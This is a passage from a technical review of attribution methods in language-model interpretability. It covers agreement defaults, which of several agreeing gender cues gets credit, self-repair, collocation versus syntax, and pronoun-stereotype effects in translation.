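| Singular, singular | 78.3 | 95.5 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
| Singular, plural | 54.8 | 94.0 | 83.8 | 93.5 |
| Plural, singular | 93.3 | 54.6 | 82.5 | 8.8 |
| Plural, plural | 96.8 | 59.5 | 97.0 | 9.0 |

For the SHA-RNN, plural subjects scored higher for the plural verb in only 9% of sentences, although the model usually chose the plural verb. Singular subjects scored higher for the singular verb in at least 92%. The subject therefore scored higher for the singular verb about equally often whether it was singular or plural.

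A score can depend on the subject's number even when it favours the wrong verb. Suppose the singular verb scores 1.5 higher than the plural verb when the subject is "boy", and 0.5 higher when it is "boys". The plural subject fails the task, but making the subject plural has still shifted the difference by 1.0 towards the correct verb. The pass rate misses this shift because of a fixed lean towards the singular, but comparing the two differences would reveal it.

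Default reasoning could still be the explanation, although Kersten and colleagues doubted this because their models were accurate for both singular and plural subjects. The LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied was also accurate for both, and despite its singular default, it made more errors with singular subjects and plural attractors than with plural subjects and singular attractors. Accuracy depends on the whole logit, in which the words and other constants can outweigh a default. The method could also have included part of a default in the subject's score, since it counts the subject's interactions with intercepts as part of the subject's contribution.

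However, the results do not suggest that all models share one default. On the corresponding Dutch sentences, the SHA-RNN again passed much more often for singular subjects (82–83%) than for plural ones (21%), but the LSTM passed more often for plural subjects (70–71%) than for singular ones (48–56%). Kersten and colleagues left the cause open.

Passing the task is also weak evidence that the model chooses the correct verb. With a singular subject and a plural attractor, the English LSTM passed in 94% of sentences but chose the correct verb in only 55%. Its subject scores looked right, but the rest of the sentence or the model's constants often determined the verb.

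### How to read a negative score

*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020), a paper on a software library for analysing neural networks, gives an example of such an error in DistilRoBERTa, a transformer that predicts missing words and was trained to imitate the larger RoBERTa. Given "The athletes above Barbara ___", it gave "approves" a higher probability than "approve". It was right in only 32.4% of sentences with a plural subject followed by a name, compared with 85.3% when an ordinary singular noun replaced the name.

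Jumelet split the logits of both verbs into a score for each word and one for the model's constants. According to this analysis, "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the negative contributions from other inputs. A general singular default would not explain the model's trouble with names, because the model was right in only 81.5% of sentences where the subject was singular too.

A word with a negative score for one verb's logit can still favour that verb if its score for the other verb is even lower. For example, if "Barbara" scored −0.5 for "approve" and −1.5 for "approves", it would have lowered both logits, but its contrastive score would be 1.0 in favour of "approve".

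An attractor can have a negative contrastive score even when the model gets the verb right. The negative score means that the attractor shifted the prediction toward the wrong verb, but the total across all the words and constants can still clearly favor the correct one.

### Why a subject's score can be low

A low subject score can have very different causes, and they call for different checks:

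- The model may have a default. The subject's score is then low for one number and high for the other, and the constants receive a large share.
- The attractor may have displaced the subject, for instance by drawing attention away from it. Changing the attractor's number or removing it should then change the prediction noticeably.
- The method may assign the subject's influence elsewhere, such as to "the" or to an intercept. Changing the convention then changes the score, while the model's output stays the same.

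It is hard to distinguish a default from a convention. As an example, we can consider two models without attractors, where the output is the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb.

| Model | Constant | Singular subject adds | Plural subject adds | Output for singular | Output for plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a default | 3 | 0 | −6 | 3 | −3 |
| Without a default | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

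The two models give identical outputs for singular and plural subjects, so no test on those subjects can distinguish them. A method that replaces the subject with an average of singular and plural nouns would give scores of 3 and −3 in both. The models differ only when the input has no number, where the first predicts a singular verb and the second favors neither form. Deciding whether a model has a default therefore requires either a choice about what counts as an input without number or evidence about how the model represents number internally.

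### Newer models represent the plural more than the singular

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) looks inside transformers of up to 8 billion parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal values as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one time. In the word embeddings of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, almost every feature that influenced the verb's number was high for plural nouns and low for singular ones, although an autoencoder could have learned a separate feature for each. At the output of Pythia-70m, one feature promotes singular verbs by default, and plural nouns act mainly by suppressing it.

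They also took pairs of sentences that differed only in the subject's number and swapped the value of a single feature between them. The table shows how far the swap moved the verb preference towards the other sentence's, for each model's strongest feature in sentences with a prepositional phrase.

| Model | Plural subject given the singular value | Singular subject given the plural value |
|---|---|---|
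| Pythia-70m | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 33% | 67% |

In the two smaller models, removing the plural marking had more effect than adding it, which Solinsky and Pakhomov take as further evidence that the singular is the unmarked case. In Llama, the largest model, adding the marking had more effect. The case for a singular default in Llama therefore rests on the near-absence of singular features, not on the effects of the swaps.

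In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for Pythia-1b with a different method. They used a relative of LRP to score the model's neurons instead of its input words, then tested the best candidates by changing their activity. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Its ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns about as they do to words that aren't nouns. Swapping the circuit's activity between singular and plural sentences had 83% of the effect of swapping the subject. Some neurons near the output oppose the correct verb, so negative contributions are part of how the model normally handles agreement.

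*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a late neuron that responds to the singular pronoun "it", so the singular is not always just the absence of plural marking. It also finds neurons for the subject's number at the preposition after the subject. Similarly, Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that BERT spreads the subject's number to other positions when a sentence contains further number cues. A high score at the preposition in a middle layer may therefore reflect the subject's number, copied to that position.

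Behaviour during training is weaker evidence for a default. Yao and colleagues found that early versions of their models always preferred singular verbs, but they tested only forms of "be" and "have". Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that early versions preferred "is" to "are" but preferred the plural forms of other verbs. In each case, the preferred form was the more frequent one. The models then tended to match the verb to the nearest noun, and only later became more accurate on sentences with conflicting nouns. An early preference for "is" may therefore reflect word frequency. Frequency explains less of what Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m, because their measure of verb preference combined 367 verb pairs.

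A default would also help explain why plural attractors are stronger than singular ones, as von der Malsburg and Padó found in eleven transformers. If models mark only the plural, a plural attractor adds a stronger misleading signal than a singular one. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced one such error in Pythia-70m. In "The lawyers that the minister ___", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the model copies a plural feature from "lawyers" to every later position in the clause. Removing that feature from the last position eliminated much of the interference.

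## Which word gets the credit when several say the same thing?

A model's choice of word is enough to show which cue it used when the cues conflict, but not when they all support the same word. Biographies are full of agreeing cues because they keep referring to one person. Amirzadeh and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and marked the words that can reveal the person's gender, such as names, pronouns and nouns like "actor".

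One biography introduces Ron Masak as "an American actor". The next sentence begins with "He" and ends with "much of his work is in theater". The model has to predict "his", and the cues are "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He". The balanced test set had 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six, or 1,435 in total.

Amirzadeh and colleagues tested the base versions of BERT, which sees the words on both sides of the gap, and GPT-2, which sees only the words before it. They also fine-tuned both models, training them further on 2,525 other biographies to choose between male and female pronouns. This raised BERT's accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% and GPT-2's from 66.7% to 77.9%.

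### Zeroing and patching

Both of their measures change a word's value, the content that an attention head passes on, and leave the attention weights in that layer alone. The first is Value Zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the model and record the numbers at the target's position after the layer.
2. Compute the layer again with one word's value set to zero in every attention head.
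3. Measure the cosine distance between the two results, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

The procedure covers every word and layer. Amirzadeh and colleagues then scaled the scores to add up to 1 for each text.

Removing the word altogether would also change the attention weights. In the earlier example of a head that attends to "cat" and "dogs", blocking attention to "cat" lowered the output from 3 to −5, because "dogs" then received the full weight. Zeroing the value of "cat" leaves the weight of "dogs" at 0.2, so the output falls only to −1.

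*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested Value Zeroing on sentences where a single word determines the correct form. Value Zeroing identified that word more clearly than the other layer-by-layer measures did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. The method works less well when cues agree, because cosine distance ignores vector length. Suppose the target's position holds (4, 0) and two cues each add (0, 2), which makes (4, 4). Removing one cue gives (4, 2), at a distance of 0.05 from the original. Removing both gives (4, 0), at a distance of 0.29, nearly six times as far. Cosine distance also has no sign, and it doesn't show whether the change involved gender.

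The second measure, activation patching, is based on the model's prediction instead. It replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a different text. Here, the second text switches the gender of every cue, so it is about Amy Willinsky, an actress, and "He" becomes "She". Amirzadeh and colleagues ran the model on this text and stored the values of all its words. They then ran the original text, replacing one word's value at one layer with the stored value. The score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct pronoun.

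### First cue or last cue

By both measures, BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. In BERT, the early cues contributed more from the middle layers onwards. The original model relied on the first two cues, and the fine-tuned one mostly on the first. In GPT-2, the later cues contributed more from the early layers onwards, and the first cue contributed least. Fine-tuning strengthened this pattern too.

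GPT-2 was an exception when a text had only two cues, because patching the first had more effect than patching the second. Amirzadeh and colleagues explain that the second cue is usually a surname, which doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. The replacement surnames, "Walker" and "Willinsky", were also the same for men and women, so the patch added no opposite-gender word at that position.

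BERT's first cue was normally a first name, so the model might have relied on it because it was a name, not because it came first. To check this, the researchers deleted the surname and replaced the first name with "he" or "she". The Value Zeroing scores followed the same pattern as before in both models. The researchers did not report this check for patching.

The results depend on the measure. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, gave a pattern as random as raw attention's. Only one alternative agreed with Value Zeroing. It scales each attention weight by the size of the transmitted values, and it was available only for BERT.

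A high score at "He" may also reflect information from earlier words rather than the word "He" itself. Each position in GPT-2 receives information from earlier positions, so by the middle layers the position of "He" may carry gender information copied from "Ron" and "actor". Because the second text changes every cue, patching "He" at a middle layer replaces this copied information too. GPT-2 cannot copy information from "He" back to "Ron", so the effect favours later cues. Copying probably doesn't fully explain the preference for later cues, because that preference already appeared in the early layers, where less copying has taken place.

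### Changing one cue at a time

Each patch changed one cue and left the others intact. Like a leave-one-out score, the result measures what a cue adds to the rest but can't show whether it would be enough alone. Two invented rules for choosing between "his" and "her" illustrate the difference. The first uses only "He", while the second predicts "his" only if "He" and at least one other cue are male.

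| Cues changed to female | Follow "He" | "He" plus any other cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | his | his |
| One of "Ron", "Masak", "actor" | his | his |
| "He" | her | her |
| "Ron", "Masak" and "actor" | his | her |
| All four | her | her |

Under both rules, changing one cue at a time gives all the credit to "He" and none to the other three cues. Under the second rule, however, those three cues together matter as much as "He".

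Patching every subset of four cues takes 16 runs, including the run with no patch. The original experiment covers five of these at a given layer. Among the other runs, the four that change three cues would show whether the one remaining male cue is enough to maintain the prediction, and the six that change two would show which two cues can substitute for each other. Doing this for the whole test set would take about 36,000 runs per layer, which is feasible for models this small.

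Patching in the opposite cue is different from removing the cue. Patching in "Ron" may be enough to make a model produce "his" when no other word reveals gender, but not when three words point to a woman. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), on translation models, uses 1,582 pairs of sentences that differ only in a cue such as "she" or "he", and adds a version with "they" to show which gender a model prefers without a male or female cue. Patching in values from such a neutral text would come closer to removing a cue.

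The scores also depend on how confident the model was. If "his" and "her" were the only options, lowering the logit difference from 2 to 0 would reduce the probability of "his" from 0.88 to 0.50. Lowering it from 6 to 4 would reduce the probability by less than 0.02. When many cues agree, a model may be so confident that an influential cue gets a tiny score.

Finally, Amirzadeh and colleagues analysed only texts where the model predicted the pronoun correctly. After fine-tuning, this excluded about 2% of texts for BERT but 22% for GPT-2, so the two models' averages come from different sets of texts. The results also don't show which cues GPT-2 failed to use when it predicted the wrong pronoun.

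### Causes that each suffice

Philosophers call this problem causal overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it. If we test each rock by whether the bottle would have stayed whole without it, neither counts as a cause.

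That test comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, whose best-known version is David Lewis's from 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In its simplest form, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers, though not Lewis, think overdetermination shows that something can fail this test and still be a cause. Similarly, in experiments on models, a component may have played a part in a behaviour even if changing that component leaves the behaviour the same (*Representation in large language models*, 2025).

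Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is normally inactive. For the biographies, the second test runs the text about Amy Willinsky and patches in one male cue at a time. A cue that changes "her" to "his" is sufficient even when all the other cues are female. This takes only one extra run per cue, but it misses pairs of cues that work only together.

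It is unclear how often true overdetermination occurs in language models. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. One of the biographies fits this additive pattern. It had four cues, and patching any of them changed the confidence of both BERT and GPT-2.

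Some newer methods give repeated information no credit by design. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score a passage by how much information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. In their motivating example, someone asks the way to a café, one person says to turn left, and a second merely repeats the first. They want the first person to get the credit, but they also prove that their score gives exact duplicates zero each. These scores can help find passages that one could delete individually, but deleting every passage with a score of zero could remove the only evidence for the answer.

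### When the network makes up for a loss

Redundancy can also arise inside the network, where later components sometimes compensate for a change to an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a simple case in which one component supplies a signal and a second supplies nothing. If an experimenter sets the first to zero, the second supplies the signal and the output stays the same.

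This differs from two rocks hitting a bottle at once, because the second component contributes nothing until the first one fails. Philosophers call this preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Removing Billy's rock has no effect unless Suzy's is also removed.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report results for a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. In a story where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Removing them lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

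Gong and colleagues prove that any score based on a component's activity, gradient and individual removal can be the same for a completely silent backup as for an irrelevant component. They instead measure the effect of removing each head with and without the main heads in place, and rank heads by how much the effect increases when the main heads are gone. This ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The same idea would work for the biographies, by patching the first cue and then checking which of the others has become more important.

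However, a component that seems to start compensating when another is removed may have been active all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal strength to its opposite, and measured how 81 later components responded. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the signal, rather than switching on at some point. Of these, 52 already counteracted the signal in the intact model, and did so less as it weakened.

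For example, a cue might add 4 to a logit difference while a later component that responds to it subtracts 1. Changing the cue to neutral removes both effects, so the difference falls by 3. It would also fall by 3 if nothing opposed the first cue but another cue acted as a backup, adding 1 only once the first was neutral. Testing the first cue at intermediate strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did with neurons, can help distinguish the two cases.

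Compensation could affect the biography results because each patch changes a cue at only one layer, and later layers can still use its original value. The fine-tuned models may compensate more. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that compensation for one attention head grew during fine-tuning on sentences like the one about Mary and John, though it calls this result preliminary.

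### Larger models

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the biography experiment on larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 did not show this pattern. In models that do, a high Value Zeroing score at one layer could reflect information that the next layer partly removes, which would complicate a replication.

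The closest newer study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), uses texts in which the cues favor different pronouns. It tests ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all of which, like GPT-2, predict each word from the words before it. A typical text uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer, and the model has to choose the next pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" is the most recent, and "he" fits the stereotype of a technician.

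Trinley and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts each model's choices from these three influences. In nearly all models, the fit worsened most when they left out both recency and stereotype, while leaving out the technician's stated pronoun often made little difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one attention head that promoted the customer's pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test texts.

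*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) also found that an earlier pronoun for a different person predicted the models' choices better than stereotypes or grammatical case did. Both results fit GPT-2's preference for the last cue, but a recent pronoun that overrides conflicting cues may add little when the earlier cues agree with it.

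## Can attribution tell grammar from word association?

In the texts by Trinley and colleagues, the stereotype of a technician and the pronoun already used for that technician favoured different words. Ordinary text rarely separates association from other cues this cleanly, because grammatically related words also tend to occur together. A high score for "dogs" in "The dogs bark" is therefore weak evidence of syntax.

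The overlap is regular enough that linguists have used it to find grammatical structure. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* links pairs of words in a sentence, such as "Northern" and "Ireland", and labels each link with the amount of information the two words share. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) cites evidence that when two words are grammatically linked, their parts of speech share more information than those of unlinked words the same distance apart.

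The usual measure of association between two words is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose "dogs" is one word in 10,000 and "bark" is one in 100,000. By chance, "dogs bark" would make up one in a billion pairs of neighbouring words. If it actually makes up one in a million, it is a thousand times as common as chance predicts, and its PMI is about 10 bits. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words occur together less often than chance predicts.

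### Which words get high scores?

Oh and Schuler used PMI to study what the most influential context words have in common. They scored context words in OPT-125M, a 2022 transformer with about 125 million parameters, using their token-wise decomposition, which measures a word's influence as a fall in the next word's log-probability. The texts included news, conversations and blogs, in which annotators had marked the grammar and the expressions that refer to the same thing. For each predicted word, they kept only the context word with the highest score, which gave 162,882 pairs.

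They then fitted a linear regression to these scores. It began with three control variables: the position of the predicted word, its distance from the context word, and its log-probability. To these they added four properties of each pair:

- Adjacent PMI, based on how often the two words are neighbours in a large newswire corpus.
- Document PMI, based on how often they occur in the same document.
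- Syntactic dependency, a yes-or-no variable for whether a direct grammatical link, such as that between verb and subject, joins the two words.
- Coreference, a yes-or-no variable for whether the words belong to expressions for the same person or thing.

The stepwise regression repeatedly added whichever remaining property most improved its fit, measured by log-likelihood. The first column of numbers below gives these improvements. The coefficients come from the final regression and give the change in score that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the property.

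| Property | Gain in fit, stepwise | Coefficient | Gain if entered first | Gain if entered last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent PMI | 6,151 | 1.22 | 6,151 | 2,473 |
| Document PMI | 3,195 | 1.29 | 5,076 | 2,690 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1,982 | 1.06 | 3,860 | 2,005 |
| Coreference | 26 | 0.12 | 239 | 26 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that transformers rely primarily on collocation, as when "wedding" helps predict "groom", and only then on syntactic dependencies and coreference.

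### Does collocation come first?

The stepwise gains, like the attribution scores they are meant to explain, depend on how shared credit is divided. Grammatically linked words tend to have high PMI, so the two properties explain some of the same variation. Stepwise regression credits all of this shared improvement to the property it adds first. Adjacent PMI is therefore scored as if it were the only cue, while coreference gets something like a leave-one-out score.

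The last two columns of the table treat the properties equally by giving the gain for each when it is added first and when it is added last. Oh and Schuler's appendix reports the gains for adding each property first, directly after the control variables. The gains for adding each one last can be calculated from the t-values they publish for the final regression. Adjacent PMI's gain is about three times dependency's in the stepwise results, but only 1.2 times as large when each is added last. Document PMI has a larger gain than either when added last. The coefficients are similarly close.

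Adjacent PMI loses so much partly because it overlaps with document PMI, which also measures collocation. Together, the two PMI measures improve the fit by 9,346 if they enter before dependency and by 7,468 if they enter after it. Dependency improves the fit by 3,860 if it enters first and by 1,982 if it enters second. Averaging over the two orders, as a Shapley value would, gives about 8,400 to collocation and 2,900 to dependency. Collocation as a group explains more of the variation in either order, so this part of the conclusion holds.

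However, the regression explains only why some top-ranked words score higher than others. It doesn't explain why a word ranked first, because the data exclude lower-ranked words. Even if the subject were the top-ranked word for every verb, the regression could still find that its score varied mainly with PMI.

The scores also don't compare the predicted word with a specific alternative, called a foil. After "The dogs", grammar may only require a plural verb, while word association favours "bark" over thousands of other verbs. Association could therefore get most of the credit even in a model that never makes an agreement error.

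The two kinds of property also differ in detail. PMI is a graded measure estimated from a huge corpus, but the dependency variable treats a noun's link to "the" like a verb's link to its subject. PMI also reflects some grammar, since "dogs bark" is common partly because "dogs" can be the subject of "bark". Oh and Schuler found that their scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms, so the same regression on another method's scores might produce a different ranking.

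### Grammatical links and earlier mentions

In another experiment, Oh and Schuler used 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how often high-scoring words are grammatically linked to the predicted word. If a predicted word had links to two earlier words, they checked whether the two highest-scoring earlier words in the sentence were the linked ones. Overall, 56.2% of the high-scoring words were linked, compared with 29.2% of words chosen at random.

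| Link | Precision (%) | Random choice (%) | Mean adjacent PMI | Mean document PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 82.6 | 36.0 | 4.36 | 2.17 |
| Parts of a compound | 80.4 | 39.6 | 4.97 | 2.93 |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4 | 22.0 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Verb and subject | 61.2 | 39.8 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Noun and modifying noun | 53.8 | 26.1 | −0.41 | 1.84 |
| Verb and oblique noun | 52.5 | 24.3 | −0.68 | 1.54 |
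| Noun and case marker | 52.4 | 28.0 | −0.29 | 1.08 |
| Noun and determiner | 52.0 | 36.5 | 1.51 | 1.08 |

Precision is highest for the two links with the strongest association, and Oh and Schuler suggest that collocation may explain the apparent connection between the model's predictions and syntax. Across these eight links, precision and adjacent PMI correlate at about 0.88, but a random choice is also right more often for some links than for others. Subtracting the precision of a random choice lowers the correlation to about 0.51, which is weak support for the collocation explanation with only eight data points.

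Oh and Schuler point out that direct objects are the exception. Precision for direct objects is 48 percentage points above a random choice, the largest margin of any link, although verbs and their objects have an adjacent PMI of only 0.91. This could be evidence that the model uses the grammatical link itself. Adjacent PMI could also be missing the association between the two words, because a verb and its object often have a word between them, as in "eat the apple".

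To test coreference, Oh and Schuler checked whether the highest-scoring context word for each expression that refers back to something belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing. Their baseline chose the most recent word with the same part of speech. The highest-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention much more often than the baseline word for singular proper nouns (61.2% against 23.2%), but less often for personal pronouns (26.6% against 36.8%) and possessive pronouns (23.3% against 36.5%). Repetition explains much of the success with proper nouns. The main word of a singular proper noun had already appeared in an earlier mention in 69% of cases, and an earlier "Mary" makes a later "Mary" more likely whether or not the model tracks who is meant.

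The failure on pronouns doesn't show that OPT-125M ignored their antecedents, because the scores again have no foil. Yin and Neubig's method ranked antecedents much higher when they compared each pronoun with one of a different gender.

### Two attribution studies from 2025

In a study of larger models, grammar seems to get the most credit. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) applied integrated gradients to five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters as they predicted words in a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The highest-scoring words carried a larger share of the chapter's syntactic features than of its semantic or story-related ones.

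This does not contradict Oh and Schuler. A syntactic feature here is the context word's own part of speech or grammatical role, not its link to the predicted word, and the analysis does not control for how often the two words occur together. "Dogs" would count as a noun and a subject even if the model used it to predict "bark" only because the two words often appear together. Proietti and colleagues cite Oh and Schuler's paper for models' reliance on both collocation and syntax.

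In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) asked whether attribution maps in translation reflect surface associations or linguistic relations. They computed maps for existing translation models using attention, Value Zeroing and saliency, a gradient-based method. They kept only the highest-scoring match in each row of a map, then compared these matches with pairs of source and target words that had the same part of speech or the same grammatical role. For French to English, the attention map included 26.6% of the pairs with the same part of speech and 11.3% of those with the same role. The saliency map included 25.3% and 11.9%, and the Value Zeroing map 14.6% and 6.0%.

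These percentages can't show whether attribution tells grammar from word association. Two words have the same role if both are subjects, for example, even if they belong to different clauses and neither translates the other. A correct translation often has the same role as the original word and a strong association with it, so a match between "chien" and "dog" could reflect either grammar or association. The percentages also can't get very high. If a French noun has the same part of speech as four English nouns, a map that gives it only one match can include at most one of those four pairs.

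Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained new translation models with the maps built into their attention. For French to English, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.8 to about 40 with attention or Value Zeroing, but only to 30.0 with saliency. The models needed the maps during testing too, and each map came from a source sentence together with its translation, so part of the gain may come from information about that translation.

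### Gendered nouns and job titles

Jumelet and colleagues changed the kind of cue instead of classifying the words afterwards. They used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with a male or female subject and a male or female object. In one set, the nouns had a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride". In the other, they were job titles with only a stereotyped gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each set had 500 sentences for each of the four gender combinations.

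They split the logits of "he" and "she" with Generalised Contextual Decomposition, using the same LSTM as in their work on verbs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which "he" scored higher than "she". The figures for the subject and object leave out the last layer's intercepts, which favour "he" regardless of the sentence.

| Subject, object | Gendered nouns: full model | Subject's part | Object's part | Job titles: full model | Subject's part | Object's part |
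|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 86.4 | 0.8 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 84.0 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 0.6 | 97.2 | 88.8 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.0 |

A gendered noun's contribution almost always favours the pronoun that matches its gender. Stereotypically male job titles favour "he", but so do stereotypically female ones in about four out of five sentences. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats a doctor as male but doesn't treat a nurse as female.

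Some of this preference may come from the model's default rather than from the word "nurse", because the nouns' parts still include their interactions with the gate intercepts. The intercepts' own part favours "he" in 85% to 91% of the job-title sentences.

According to the paper's abstract, the method can separate semantic heuristics, syntactic cues and the model's own biases. The experiment supports the claim about biases, since it isolates a preference for "he" that is not attributed to any word. It gives little evidence that the method separates semantics from syntax. Syntax does not determine the answer in any of the sentences, because "he" could refer to the father and "she" to the woman. "King" also occurs with "he" in ordinary text, so its score could reflect the word's meaning, gender agreement or a memorised association, and the decomposition returns the same kind of number for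 all three. The distinction between "bride" and "nurse" comes from the choice of test words, not from how the method divides the logit.

### Varying grammar and association separately

The best-known way to separate agreement from association is to replace the content words of a sentence with random words of the same grammatical form. In Linzen's example, "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy" must still be followed by "bark" and not "barks", although ideas do not bark. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the replacement removes helpful cues from meaning and word frequency. Linzen reports that LSTMs did worse on such sentences than on the originals, but better than one would expect if they had relied only on association.

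Transformers show a similar loss. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, BERT and human participants both made more agreement errors on nonsensical sentences, especially when an attractor was present. The effect was larger for BERT.

These experiments measured accuracy, but the design also works with attribution scores. Suppose a contrastive method, with "bark" as the target and "barks" as the foil, gives the following invented scores to four subjects:

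| | Goes with barking | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | dogs: 2.0 | lamps: 1.4 |
| Singular | dog: −1.6 | lamp: −1.2 |

Changing the subject from singular to plural raises the score by 3.6 for dogs and by 2.6 for lamps. The 2.6 can't come from a stored pair like "dogs bark", because "lamps" has no such association with the verb. The additional 1.0 for dogs appears only when the noun also suits the verb.

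The comparison is valid only if the model treats nonsense as it treats ordinary text, and the extra errors suggest that it may not. Random words also remove only the associations between particular words, and a sequence of parts of speech can still be a misleading cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests whether models link such sequences to subject areas, using templates that keep the sequence fixed but replace the words with synonyms, antonyms or nonsense such as "Common Jell-O orbits".

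Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, varied number agreement and plausibility independently and measured how a verb's attention was divided between two nouns. Their sentences begin "The drawer with the handle" and continue with a verb such as "cut". Changing "handle" to "handles" makes the second noun match the verb in number, "knife" makes it a plausible thing to cut with, and "knives" does both. In GPT-2, one attention head attended more to the second noun only when it matched in number, and another only when it was plausible. In a small recurrent model with a single attention head, both kinds of match affected attention, and their effects were additive.

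Attention weights are poor attribution scores, so this doesn't show how much each match changed GPT-2's predictions. But it suggests that separate parts of a model can handle grammar and association, and a score for the whole word would add the two together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a similar example with attribution to a model's parameters. To continue "The princess lost" with "her", a model has to expect a possessive pronoun and associate princesses with female pronouns. The two largest positive attributions to "her" came from different pathways. The most demanding test of the 150-component graph lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, so the graph was still incomplete.

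### Pronouns against stereotypes in translation

Translation offers a natural crossed design, because Spanish or Italian must mark a person's gender where English need not. In "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room", the pronoun says that the housekeeper is male and the stereotype suggests a woman. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, crossed the two cues and used integrated gradients to score the pronoun's influence on the translated job title. They tested Flan-T5 and mT0, with 11 and 13 billion parameters. The results for Spanish were:

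| Pronoun | Job's stereotype | Flan-T5: score | Flan-T5: correct | mT0: score | mT0: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | male | 0.174 | 39% | 0.201 | 12% |
| Female | female | 0.161 | 76% | 0.203 | 37% |
| Male | female | 0.150 | 80% | 0.177 | 86% |
| Male | male | 0.162 | 95% | 0.189 | 94% |

In mT0, female pronouns score higher than male ones, yet the model usually translates the job title as masculine anyway. The scores are vector lengths, which have no sign, so they can't show which gender a pronoun supported. They also don't compare the chosen translation with an alternative (a foil), so they may include the pronoun's influence on which job title the model chose. Attanasio and colleagues report that models gave the pronoun about 14% less weight when they mistranslated female referents, but the caption of their table implies the opposite.

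The scores were still useful for choosing examples. Attanasio and colleagues picked four sentences in which the pronoun had scored low and added them, with correct translations, to Flan-T5's prompt. Accuracy for Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% with randomly chosen examples.

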